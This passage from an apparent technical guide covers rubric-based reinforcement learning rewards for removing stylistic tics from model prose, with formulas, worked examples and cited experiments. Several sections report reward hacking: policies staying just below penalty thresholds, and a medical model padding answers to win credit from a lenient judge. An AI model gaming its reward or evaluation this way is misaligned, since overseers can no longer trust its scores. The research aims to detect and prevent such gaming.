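A developer can describe the same concern as a fault ("uses stock phrases") or as a virtue ("has a distinctive voice"). *Before the Rollout Ends* recommends using whichever version separates responses better, and never both. It reserves penalties for clear failures, not for responses that merely lack a desirable quality. For tics, a fault is usually easier to apply because the judge can point to it. Rajendhran and colleagues found that a policy can meet a request for a distinctive voice by adding ornament.

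Penalties alone don't describe good writing either. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version of their model only to imitate human stories. On the benchmark it scored 2.1 out of 20 for purple prose, much better than GPT-5.4's 6.8, but 19.5 for amateurishness. A dull story can avoid every listed flourish, so a rubric needs some items that only a good story can satisfy.

A yes/no item is enough for a fault that is either present or absent, such as opening with praise. A graded item suits faults that can occur many times, such as stock phrases. If every story in a group contains at least one stock phrase, a yes/no item can't separate them, but a graded item still favours a story with one over a story with ten. Under the prompt for writing agent criteria in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a criterion is similarly useful only if the judge would reach different answers on failing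 and successful runs. If nearly every run triggers it, the model that writes the criteria should replace it with a sharper version.

### Items written for each prompt

All these rubrics stay fixed across prompts, but *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) generates a new one for every writing request. A language model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, using "observable checkpoints rather than vague impressions". It then merges them into five to eight, at least half of them specific to the request, and describes the scores for each quality in two-point steps, from clear failure to full satisfaction. The judge applies the same rubric to all eight responses sampled for that prompt.

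How carefully the model builds the rubric seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues trained one four-billion-parameter writer with these rubrics and another with rubrics generated in a single step. The first scored 0.863 on WritingBench, a general writing benchmark, and the second scored 0.766. In the initial training on example answers, using single-step rubrics even led to a slightly lower score than using no rubric (0.719 against 0.725). These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show whether either method reduced tics.

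Items written for each prompt suit qualities that depend on the task. A eulogy and a product description need different tones, so a fixed item on warmth would be wrong for one of them. But the model that writes the rubric is given only the request, so it can't identify the policy's habits, such as beginning most replies with "Okay" or naming every lighthouse keeper Elias. Finding those habits requires counting them across many responses. A developer can keep a fixed list of measured tics and generate exceptions for each prompt, such as allowing "once upon a time" in a fairy tale.

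Zhao and colleagues also show the rubric to the writer, in training and in later use. This makes sense for requirements such as audience and tone. With a tic, though, a developer couldn't tell whether the writer had lost the habit or was only following its prompt. A developer who wants the habit gone without a reminder should keep such items out of the writer's prompt.

### A rate and a single occurrence

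Even a clearly worded item can't fully solve the problem that a tic depends on how often something appears across many responses, while the judge sees only one. In another of Rubicon's published samples, a story about an old lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle, the trained and untrained models both name the keeper Elias. Nothing is wrong with the name in either story, and only someone who knows how often models use it, as shown by Hamilton and Mimno's counts, has a reason to object.

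Human readers also have trouble recognizing generic prose from a single sample. In the evaluation of POLARIS, two annotators rated writing samples from three models on the same 20 prompts. One of them gave a wedding speech the top mark of 5 and called it "perfectly serviceable", but added that the outputs were "generic when viewed side by side". The automatic judge scored the speech without that comparison and gave it 95 out of 100.

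Suppose a developer penalizes the feature every time it appears. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group contain it and each of those loses $\lambda$ points, the group's mean falls by $\lambda p$. The penalty therefore changes the advantages by

$$\Delta A_{\text{with}} = -\lambda(1-p), \qquad \Delta A_{\text{without}} = +\lambda p$$

Each response that contains the feature loses 0.2λ relative to the mean when 80% of responses contain it, and 0.9λ when only 10% do. If human writers also use the feature in 10% of comparable texts, the policy no longer overuses it, but the penalty still pushes its rate down because the formula doesn't include the human rate. Unless something else in the reward or the training favours the feature, the policy has an incentive to stop using it altogether. That is fine for opening praise, which few readers would miss, but not for "However" at the start of a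 sentence.

For a feature that can occur several times in one response, the item can set a threshold. Boggia's figures for "not X but Y" in oratory work out at about 1.7 uses in a 500-word speech for models and 0.7 for human speakers. If the uses occur independently, different thresholds would flag these shares of speeches:

| Uses needed to flag a speech | Human speeches flagged | Model speeches flagged |
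|---|---|---|
| One or more | 53% | 81% |
| Two or more | 17% | 50% |
| Three or more | 4% | 24% |

An item that forbids the construction would penalize over half of the human speeches. One that penalizes only three or more uses would spare nearly all of them but miss three-quarters of the model speeches. The true figures would differ, because real uses probably cluster in the speeches of people who like the construction. The policy can also learn to stay just below the threshold. If every speech contained exactly two uses, the average would be higher than before training, but the three-use item would never apply.

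A threshold can't help with a feature that occurs at most once per response, such as an opening word or a moral in the last paragraph. The developer can instead treat the feature as always wrong, which suits opening praise. The developer can also have the judge decide whether it is justified in context, as Rajendhran and colleagues do, but the judge may find each "Okay" acceptable on its own. A third option is to count the feature across responses and penalize it only while too large a share of them contain it.

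Comparing responses directly gives the judge slightly more information. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot's judge scored pairs of responses against the rubrics. In a pair, the judge can notice a tic that only one response has. If both stories are about Elias, the judge can't prefer either on that point, and two responses are far too few to estimate how often a tic occurs.

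Under predictability, one of Rajendhran and colleagues' items lists imagery that recurs "across many LLM-generated stories", such as "a tapestry of emotions". The judge can apply this only if it can already recognize the images the policy overuses, so a developer would do better to put the measured patterns into the item.

### Rewriting "sounds natural"

"The response sounds natural" is a poor style item, because a judge can't point to the words that decided the score. Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each item in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge. *DRACO* adds that an item should test exactly one thing and come from mistakes actually observed. The first step is therefore to ask what sounded unnatural in real responses. Suppose the answer is that the model keeps rejecting descriptions that nobody proposed. The item could then read:

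> Find each sentence that rejects a description to replace it with another, when neither the user nor the response had suggested the rejected one. Do not count corrections of something the user wrote or of a view the response attributes to someone. Quote every sentence you count. The fault is present if any stretch of 500 words contains two or more.

The item should catch a leaflet with the lines "The library is not a building but a promise. Its shelves do not hold books; they hold possibilities," because nobody had suggested that the library was only a building or that the books were the problem. It should pass a reply to a user who wrote that whales are fish and tomatoes are vegetables: "A whale is not a fish but a mammal. Botanically, a tomato is not a vegetable but a fruit." A simple search for the construction would treat the two texts much the same. The quotations let a program count,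 so the judge only has to decide whether each sentence qualifies.

Rubicon's mountain story is a harder case. "Not a challenge to conquer, but a companion" counts, since nobody had called the mountain a challenge. The sentence before it denies that this was "a place of danger", but the snow has just given way under the narrator, so the story has already suggested danger. Judges could disagree about whether that sentence counts, and the story reaches the threshold only if it does. The developer should decide and add the sentence to the item as an example, as Huang and colleagues did with their near misses.

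The new item covers only one part of what "natural" meant. Stock images and closing morals need their own items, and the policy may develop a habit that no item describes. Rajendhran and colleagues keep one open-ended penalty, worth up to eight points, for failures that the other items miss. To use it, the judge must name a specific failure at a specific point in the story and explain why the closest existing item doesn't cover it. If the judge says only that the story "felt off", it deducts nothing.

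## Setting the weight of style against quality

To compute the reward, the developer combines the judge's verdicts on style items with a score for the rest of the response's quality. If the style penalty is too small, the policy keeps its tics because they barely lower the reward, but too large a penalty may teach it to write clean but dull text. The outcome also depends on the rule that combines the penalty with the quality score.

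### Ways to combine the scores

Under a weighted sum, the style item is one criterion among many. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and "pitfalls" 0.8. They word the pitfalls positively, so a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. They also divide the score by the total weight, so each item counts for less in a longer rubric. If a rubric has three essential, four important and two optional items, plus one pitfall about stock phrases, the weights add up to 7.2, and a response that uses stock phrases loses 0.11 out of a maximum score of 1. If the developer doubles the number of essential, important and optional items, the loss falls to 0.06.

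Developers can avoid this dilution by deducting a fixed amount from the quality score for each fault, as Baldo and colleagues do with a reward model's score.

With a veto, one fault sets the whole reward to zero. Rubicon's rule against opening praise and self-praise works this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a veto with a weighted sum, multiplying the sum by zero if the response fails an essential criterion, gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

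The fourth option is diminishing returns, where raising a criterion's score past some threshold earns little or no extra reward. This suits tics that also appear occasionally in human writing, because the policy gains little by removing the last few instances.

Huang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as Rubicon's baseline and list four additions to it. Two are the veto and saturation, their term for diminishing returns. The third, pairwise interaction, lets the effect of one criterion depend on another. A developer could use it to penalize frequent similes only in prose that is also hard to follow. The fourth, reward shaping, widens the differences between high scores, where a judge's marks tend to cluster.

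### Penalizing one response in four

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and only the best one has the tic. The subtraction in this example is 0.5.

| | First (has the tic) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Advantage without a penalty | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Advantage after the subtraction | −0.075 | +0.225 | +0.025 | −0.175 |
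| Advantage after a veto | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |

The subtraction lowers the first reward to 0.7 and the group mean from 0.9 to 0.775. The veto lowers the first reward to 0 and the mean to 0.6. Both make the whole first response less likely, including whatever made it the best of the four, though the veto does so much more strongly. Both also give a positive advantage to the third response, which is below average in quality but lacks the tic.

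If a response has advantage $A$ before the penalty, and a share $p$ of the group has the tic, a subtraction of $\lambda$ makes its advantage negative when

$$\lambda > \frac{A}{1-p}$$

For the first response, this is 0.3 / 0.75, or 0.4. A penalty of 0.3 would leave it with an advantage of +0.075, so the update would still reinforce the response, including its tic.

A penalty that small can still reduce the tic over many groups. Suppose responses with the tic score $d$ higher on quality, on average, than responses to the same prompts without it. Responses without the tic then earn a higher average reward once the penalty exceeds $d$. If $d$ is zero, any penalty is enough. A developer can estimate $d$ before training by scoring a few thousand responses and comparing those with the tic to those without it.

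A veto is riskier when the quality score comes from a reward model. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no meaning. If the reward model gave every response in the example 1 point less, the scores would be 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The veto would then lower the first response's score to 0, the same as the second's, and its advantage would be +0.15. If every score were 10 points higher than in the example, the veto would give advantages of −8.1, +2.9, +2.7 and +2.5, and the quality differences among the clean responses would hardly matter. This range is realistic, since the two reward models that Baldo and colleagues used averaged about 1 and 12 late in training. A veto therefore needs a quality score with a meaningful minimum, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1.

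### When every response has the tic

If all four responses have the tic, a subtraction cancels out, as with "tapestry" in the earlier example, and the advantages stay at +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Under a veto, all four rewards and advantages are zero, so the policy doesn't learn about quality either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a reward that is constant within a group contributes nothing, so putting the style reward on its own scale doesn't help.

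The responses in a group are most likely to all share a tic early in training, when the tic is most common. If each response independently has a 95% chance of containing it, all the responses in a group of four will have it 81% of the time, and all those in a group of 16 will have it 44% of the time. At 99%, the figures are 96% and 85%. The policy may still improve on those prompts, because what it learns from groups where only some responses have the tic can carry over. But the penalty can't correct a habit that appears in every response to every prompt. It is therefore better to introduce a penalty before the rest of the reward has spread a habit everywhere, as happened with "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories.

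A larger group of responses is more likely to include one without the tic, but takes more compute to generate and judge. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) found that the benefit for story-writing levelled off at about eight responses per prompt, although it measured overall quality rather than the removal of a habit that appears in nearly every response. A developer can also raise the sampling temperature for more varied responses, or first train the policy on human examples so that it starts with fewer tics.

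A graded item is often a simpler solution. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) recommends that a style reward rise gradually, so that a model can learn from partial success. Suppose the four responses contain the tic four, three, two and one times, and each use subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The rewards are then 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first response's advantage falls from +0.3 to +0.15.

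### The spread of quality scores

Whether 0.5 is a large penalty depends on how much the quality scores differ within a group. In this table, the developer subtracts 0.5 from the first response's score each time, and only the scale of the quality scores changes.

| Quality scores | Advantages before | Advantages after |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 8, 6 | +3, +1, −1, −3 | +2.625, +1.125, −0.875, −2.875 |
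| 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | −0.075, +0.225, +0.025, −0.175 |
| 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 | +0.03, +0.01, −0.01, −0.03 | −0.345, +0.135, +0.115, +0.095 |

The penalty hardly affects the advantages in the first row, but in the last row it determines them almost entirely, and even the worst clean response gets a positive advantage. A developer should therefore measure the usual spread within a group before choosing a weight, and measure it again if the reward model changes. Scale alone can have a large effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training a model on two signals, agreement among its answers and its own certainty. Simply adding them gave the certainty signal about ten times as much influence on the update as the agreement signal.

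A criterion's influence also depends on the judge's confidence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as the average score the judge gives to responses that satisfy it, minus the average it gives to those that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. If the gain is 0.9 for opening praise and 0.3 for over-explanation, equal weights give opening praise three times the influence.

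When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain, using the true labels, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. A developer who raises the weight of a vague style item to compensate for an uncertain judge will have the same problem, and would do better to rewrite the item.

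The original version of group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This removes the scale of the rewards but doesn't change the balance between style and quality. It also makes the style weight irrelevant in some groups. For example, if four responses tie on quality and only one of them has the penalized tic, penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 produce the same advantages.

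*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, then weights and adds them. In the four-response example, the style weight would have to be about 0.77 times the quality weight to make the first response's advantage negative, whatever the reward model's scale. Normalizing separately makes the weights easier to interpret, but it magnifies rare faults. A fault found in half the responses puts each of them about one standard deviation below the mean, while a fault found in only one of 16 puts that response nearly four below. A single mistake by the judge could therefore be the strongest signal in the group.

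### RLMR's penalty for each group

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate a new penalty for every group. They train creative-writing models with a reward model for quality and a second model that checks explicit constraints, such as word limits and required formats. In their example, a user asks for a slogan of at most 15 words. The reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows the rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them, so quality alone would favour the second.

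For a group of $n$ responses of which $k$ break a constraint, they set the penalty $\delta$ to at least

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest quality score among the violating responses and $\gamma$ is how far below the new mean they must fall. This guarantees a negative advantage for every violation. In the four-response example, with $\gamma = 0$, the threshold is 0.4 if only the first response has the fault, 0.6 if the first two have it, and 1.2 if the first three do. No penalty works if all four have it, because the denominator is zero. Liao and colleagues discard such groups and sample new prompts.

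A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLMR scored 7.93 on WritingBench and 86.65% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The same model trained with a simple average of the two scores got 7.13 and 84.04%. RLMR without the resampling scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so most of the improvement in writing seems to have come from replacing uninformative groups, and relatively little from the adaptive penalty.

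Liao and colleagues did not test the method on tics, and the guarantee may be too strict for many of them. If the first three responses in the example have the fault, a penalty of 1.2 gives advantages of 0, −0.2, −0.4 and +0.6. The policy then learns to imitate only the fourth response, which has the lowest quality. This could happen often early in training, when clean responses are rare. The method is therefore better suited to a fault that is always wrong, such as opening praise, than to a common word that the model overuses.

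### Whether good writing can make up for a tic

When a reward sums scores on several criteria, a response can make up for a fault by doing well elsewhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weighted sum raised its score on a medical benchmark's main rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the key decision right. The model had learned to score points with long lists of easy advice. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if a response satisfied a whole group, they recovered a third of the loss.

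The study found no such collapse in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained writer to the untrained one in nearly every comparison. So there is less reason to expect a weighted sum to ruin stories than to ruin diagnoses.

Vetoes also have a drawback, because they discard everything else the judge found in a response. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a veto with an equally weighted sum on three models. The veto had the lower average each time, for example 53.7 against 58.0 on Qwen3-8B across six benchmarks. The comparison used general rubrics, so it is only indirect evidence about style.

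Their own method lowers the weight of criteria that the best responses already satisfy, which is a form of diminishing returns. It averaged 60.0 on the same model. If applied to style, it would reduce a penalty's weight as the tic disappeared and increase it again if the tic came back.

The relative difficulty of the goals also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model with one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

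Avoiding a stock phrase is probably easier than writing a good story, so a developer could give credit for clean prose only to responses above a minimum quality. A dull response would then gain nothing from avoiding tics. Rubicon's veto does the reverse, giving credit for quality only if the response passes the style check. A veto seems reasonable for opening praise, which is easy to avoid without changing the rest of the answer. For over-explanation or dense metaphors, a moderate penalty scaled to severity is safer.

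### Rubicon's results and the seesaw effect

In 2025, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with Rubicon's rubrics on just over 5,000 examples. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.29 to 70.50.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| Judgemark v2 | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.35 | 79.55 |
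| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| IFScale | 54.68 | 60.79 |

Over a third of the total gain comes from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing, not how well it writes. The other six scores rose by 3.9 points on average, even though the IFEval score fell. On separate reasoning tests, the model's score fell from 63.00 to 60.35 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 63.77 to 59.43 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.50 to 81.67, and its reasoning average barely changed.

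Huang and colleagues also found what they call a "seesaw effect". A model trained only on creative and empathetic tasks lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, which tests writing under constraints. A model trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. They report that training on both types of task at once often reduced overall performance.

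Their remedy was to train in two stages. The first taught the model to follow instructions reliably, using programmatic checks and fixed rubrics. The second added open-ended, social and creative tasks, with reference answers and rubrics written for each prompt. The final model lost only 1.85 points on IFEval and gained 4.5 on Collie. Huang and colleagues call this a practical measure and don't claim that it solves the problem. Their chart compares each single-type run with the original model, so it doesn't show how much better two stages are than joint training with carefully chosen weights.

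None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of the style items. The model's writing scores could have improved because of the other rubrics, the selected training examples or the second stage as a whole. Huang and colleagues say that the rule against opening praise and self-praise allowed longer, more stable training, but they report no scores for the same run without that rule.

An ablation, which repeats training with one component removed, could separate these effects. Gunjal and colleagues ran ablations in medicine. A model trained with their full rubrics scored 0.372 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.384 without the pitfall items and 0.376 without weights, so neither component clearly helped. To test Rubicon in a similar way, researchers could train two models from the same starting point, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, with the style items in only one of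 the rewards. A third run could replace the veto with a subtraction. The researchers could repeat each run with several random seeds, then compare writing quality and count both the penalized tics and those that no item mentions.

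## Checking the judge and the rubric before trusting the score

A policy's style score can rise while readers still find its prose mechanical. The cause may be judge error, where the judge misses a tic that an item describes or reports one that isn't there, or rubric omission, where the judge applies every item correctly but none covers the fault. If a judge passes "The library is not a building but a promise" under an item that forbids the construction, the developer needs a better judge or clearer wording. A better judge won't help if the policy has switched to "More than a building, the library is a promise" and no item mentions that form.

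The most detailed measurements of both failures come from medicine and science, so they apply to writing only by analogy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each prompt. They measured judge error by comparing the training judge with stronger judges on the same rubric. They then compared the stronger judges' verdicts with and without the rubric to detect omissions from it.

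### Judge error during training

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training twice in each field, medicine and science, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% in both. During training, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per field every 25 steps, but its grades were not used as rewards.

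At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It also rose when the researchers used this judge to train larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Agreement measured before training can therefore overstate how reliable the judge will be during training, because training reinforces responses that the judge wrongly rewards.

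The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something implied as stated, or accepted something related to what the criterion asked for. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Judges could make the same errors on style items. If one item asks for plain words and no closing moral, a judge might give credit for the plain words alone. But every criterion in these training rubrics had a positive weight, so the study did not test how often judges miss a fault that should lower the score.

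In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 medical responses that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the relevant content lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 points. A developer can run a similar test on a style item by removing the tic it penalizes from a passage and checking whether the judge withdraws the penalty.

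Repeated grading by a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sampled responses $y$ to each question $x$, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write if shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, but the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. The gap can help detect judge error but probably not problems the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with what the rubric covers.

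### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

Even with the stronger training judge, the medical model became worse in ways its rubrics barely covered. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model with its starting point on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it graded without them.

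When rated without rubrics on seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded the absence of a fault. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Scores on some style criteria, such as a request for clear language without jargon, also improved even as the answers became bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance contributed to the decline, but they did not retrain the model with more penalties to test this.

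A writing rubric that mostly rewards vivid detail, emotional depth and a distinctive voice has the same imbalance. The closest evidence in fiction comes from Rajendhran and colleagues, who saw purple prose when they rewarded only positive qualities. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges without a rubric preferred a rubric-trained writer to the untrained one. This is reassuring only if those judges can recognize bad machine prose without being given a description of it.

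### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always leaving at least three. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards were still comparable. Evaluation always used the full rubric.

They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on separate benchmarks. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The decline suggests that the answers got worse,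 because a gold judge that was only stricter would have given lower scores throughout.

The table gives averages for the largest model over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the percentage of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: gold score | Medicine: overclaimed | Science: gold score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
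| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done about as well. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave an average of 27.7, worse than dropping none. Nearly every setting had only one run, so the small differences in medicine could be chance, but the gains in science are more convincing.

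Several criteria in a rubric may repeat the same requirement in different words, so if one is dropped, another can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If each of $r$ such criteria is dropped independently with probability $f$, the probability that all of them are dropped is only $f^r$. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped similar criteria together, which raised the largest model's gold score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

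Dropout is a poor fit for a style item that must always apply. If all criteria are dropped at the same rate, style keeps its average weight relative to quality, but the signal becomes noisier, especially for responses whose advantage depends on one criterion, such as one that would be excellent without its opening compliment. If the quality score comes from a reward model that is never dropped, the penalty also becomes weaker, because subtracting 0.5 half the time averages to subtracting 0.25. In the earlier four-response example, the best response, which had the tic, would then have an average advantage of about +0.11 instead of −0.075.

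Yang and colleagues suggest that each criterion could have its own dropout rate, with a rate of zero for any that must always apply, but they did not test this. A developer could apply dropout to broad positive items such as "engaging" and "well organized" and always keep the penalties. This would not add missing items to the rubric or improve the judge's detection of tics.

### Judges that favour machine prose

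Language-model judges agree only moderately well with readers about creative writing. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested them on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, using upvotes to show which story readers preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, chose the preferred story 73% of the time. Small open models chose it 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models trained on other Reddit pairs reached 78%, but training one to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%. Asking a judge to justify its scores therefore makes them easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. Newer judges may do better. People wrote all the test stories, so the benchmark can't show whether judges favour machine prose.

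In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one large open model rate 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 stories by five recent models, without revealing who wrote them. The model judge scored the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities, while the human raters scored them clearly higher on only two. For originality, the human raters gave the two sets 3.13 and 3.18 out of 5, while the judge gave the human stories 4.68 and every machine story a 5.

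The judge also tended to score stories higher when it could predict their words more easily, even when it was rating originality. A model's tics are words and constructions that it readily predicts, so this could explain why a judge rewards them. But the correlation may just reflect the judge's higher scores for machine stories, and the study used only one judge and different prompts for the two sets of stories. Outside fiction, language models acting as reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) similarly preferred research papers written by language models, which used more varied vocabulary and longer, more complex words.

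Judges may overlook bad prose even when asked to find it. Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini whether texts were slop. The models labeled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with 35% for the human annotators, and their agreement with the annotators was about zero. The low agreement is weak evidence against the models, because the annotators barely agreed with each other on that label. But the gap between 8% and 35% suggests that the models are much more lenient. When GPT-5 marked specific passages in separate calls, it marked 374, compared with the annotators' 135, and the overlap was low, so a judge can miss real faults and report false ones in the same texts.

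Using the policy's own model as the judge may inflate the score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined which medical criteria lead judges to grade their own output too generously. Negative criteria made the bias stronger, which is a concern for penalties. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed comparatively little bias, and Llama models had no strong preference for their own answers. If easily verified criteria also show less bias for prose, that is another reason to make the judge quote the exact words behind a penalty.

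A judge that scores a tic as good writing is unlikely to report it as a fault. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of responses that have the tic and a share $a$ of those that don't. A nominal penalty of $\lambda$ then costs the tic only $\lambda(s-a)$ on average. If responses with the tic score $d$ higher on quality, the reward discourages the tic only when

$$\lambda(s-a) > d$$

With a penalty of 0.5, a judge that flags 40% of tic-bearing responses and 5% of clean ones produces an effective penalty of 0.175. If the quality score is 0.2 higher for responses with the tic, the policy still gets a higher reward by using it. When the same model judges both quality and style, a preference for the tic can both raise $d$ and lower $s$.

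### Testing an item on labelled passages

To find $s$ and $a$, a developer needs hand-labelled passages. For each item, the set should include both human and model passages with the tic, and both kinds without it. If every example of the tic came from a model and every clean example from a person, a judge could score perfectly by recognizing machine text, even if it couldn't find the tic. The clean human passages should include near misses, which for "not X but Y" would be ordinary contrasts like those that misled Boggia's detector.

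Edited pairs make the test stricter. An editor can remove the tic from one passage and insert it in another, changing as little else as possible, and the judge should change its verdict each time. The developer should also hide where each passage came from, because knowing the source can bias the judge. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave AI models passages in the style of Raymond Queneau and found a 25.8-percentage-point bias against text labelled as AI-generated.

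The choice of human labellers also matters. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews studies in which ordinary readers often preferred AI-generated texts, while literary experts consistently favoured human ones. A developer who wants prose that satisfies editors should have editors label the passages. At least two editors should label each passage independently, because even professionals often disagree about broad faults of style.

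The developer then calculates recall and precision for every item, because an average over the whole rubric can hide an item that never works. Recall, $s$ in the formula above, is the share of passages with the tic that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged passages that have the tic. Either figure alone can mislead. In a creative-writing test in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a judge had to pick out the 150 creative texts among 300. It selected three, all correctly, so its precision was 100% and its recall 2%.

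Precision also depends on how common the tic is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of responses that have the tic and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. For 10,000 responses, the results are:

| Responses with the tic | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 27% |

In the last row, nearly three-quarters of the penalties fall on clean responses, although the judge is no less accurate than in the rows above. The developer would miss this problem by testing the judge only on a labelled set in which half the passages have the tic, because its precision there would be 95%. The developer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on clean passages and recalculate precision for the tic's actual frequency. If the penalty works, the tic becomes rarer during training and the judge's precision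 falls.

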